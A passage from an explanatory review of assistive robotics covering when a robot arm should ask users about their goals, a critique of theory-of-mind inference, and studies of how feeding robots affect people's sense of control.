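The robot should wait for the steady user's push but ask the unsteady user. Waiting for three pushes from the unsteady user doesn't help, because it would carry a penalty of 4.7. These penalties vary between people. If someone can answer only by slowly working a switch, a question might carry a penalty of 5, and waiting for one push would be better. If a mistake could spill boiling water, with a penalty of 200, the robot should ask even when it is 98% sure.

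The rule works only if the robot's probabilities are sensible. In the teaspoon example, a robot that trusted its model would be 88% sure of red and wouldn't ask, while one that had noticed its predictions failing would be only 58% sure and would ask. The robot should also accept "neither" as an answer.

### Does meaning come from hidden states?

Some researchers doubt that robots should infer hidden wants and beliefs at all. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, argues that this approach makes three mistaken assumptions: that behaviour gets its meaning from inner states, that understanding someone requires inference, and that a passive observer has all the necessary information. Jung thinks people create social meaning together as they respond to each other, so that a raised hand, for example, becomes a greeting partly because the other person treats it as one.

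Jung expects robots that rely on theory of mind to reach a plateau, though he doesn't want to abandon it. He would design robots to keep an interaction going and repair it when it goes wrong. Each action would also test how the person responds, and its meaning would depend on that response. If the robot's arm drifts towards the red mug and the person relaxes their grip on the joystick, the person and the robot have settled on red, even if the person had no firm preference beforehand.

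Defenders of inference can accept much of this. A robot in an assistance game already learns from how people respond to its actions, and some methods choose actions to reveal a person's goal. Jung cites a 2016 system for autonomous cars by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues as an example of modelling interaction instead of inner states, but that system predicts how drivers will respond by modelling them with a reward function learned through IRL. Some hidden facts also exist before any interaction, such as whether the person has seen the blue mug, and the robot needs to know this to interpret the first push.

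Jung's objection is stronger when preferences form during the task. The original assistance game assumes θ never changes, but the CMU proposal reports evidence that people change their goals while a robot helps them. Jain and Argall's method allows for such changes, but the robot would also need to model how its actions influence what the person wants.

### What makes people feel in control

Farhadi and colleagues argue that good inference can make a robot's help feel like an extension of the user's will, while poor inference makes the two fight each other. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, studied this using comments from people who had tried two feeding robots. Both robots act on their own but respond to natural behaviour instead of commands:

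- WAFFLE uses sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing, talking and head movements, and offers the next bite when the person seems ready.
- CRAFTT uses a camera to track facial expressions, head movements and gaze, and adjusts how fast the arm approaches and how close it comes.

Many people felt in control even though they gave no commands. Of the comments about control, 11 of 15 for WAFFLE and 13 of 15 for CRAFTT linked that feeling to the robot responding to them. One WAFFLE user with a motor impairment said, "I'm in control of the meal". Some people liked CRAFTT because it moved faster for them, and others because it moved slower.

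The feeling of control depended on the robot being reliable. When WAFFLE failed to detect that someone was still chewing, that person had to keep watching it, and some people felt they had to hold unnaturally still. A few preferred a version that waited for them to open their mouths, because they knew exactly how to control it. Some CRAFTT participants preferred the robot that didn't adapt, because it was more consistent.

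Only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments, and one researcher coded the comments for each robot. Even so, the comments help explain why Javdani's participants felt less in control when the robot did more. Some of Javdani's participants said the arm did things they hadn't expected, whereas most people who commented on control of the feeding robots could see or sense a connection between their behaviour and the robot's.

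A robot that keeps revising its model of a person could easily break that connection. If the arm stopped at the red mug yesterday and moves past it today, its user has to work out what changed. Gupta and colleagues suggest combining implicit cues with explicit controls, such as a safety override. On the kitchen arm, one button could always stop the movement, however sure the robot is about what the user wants.
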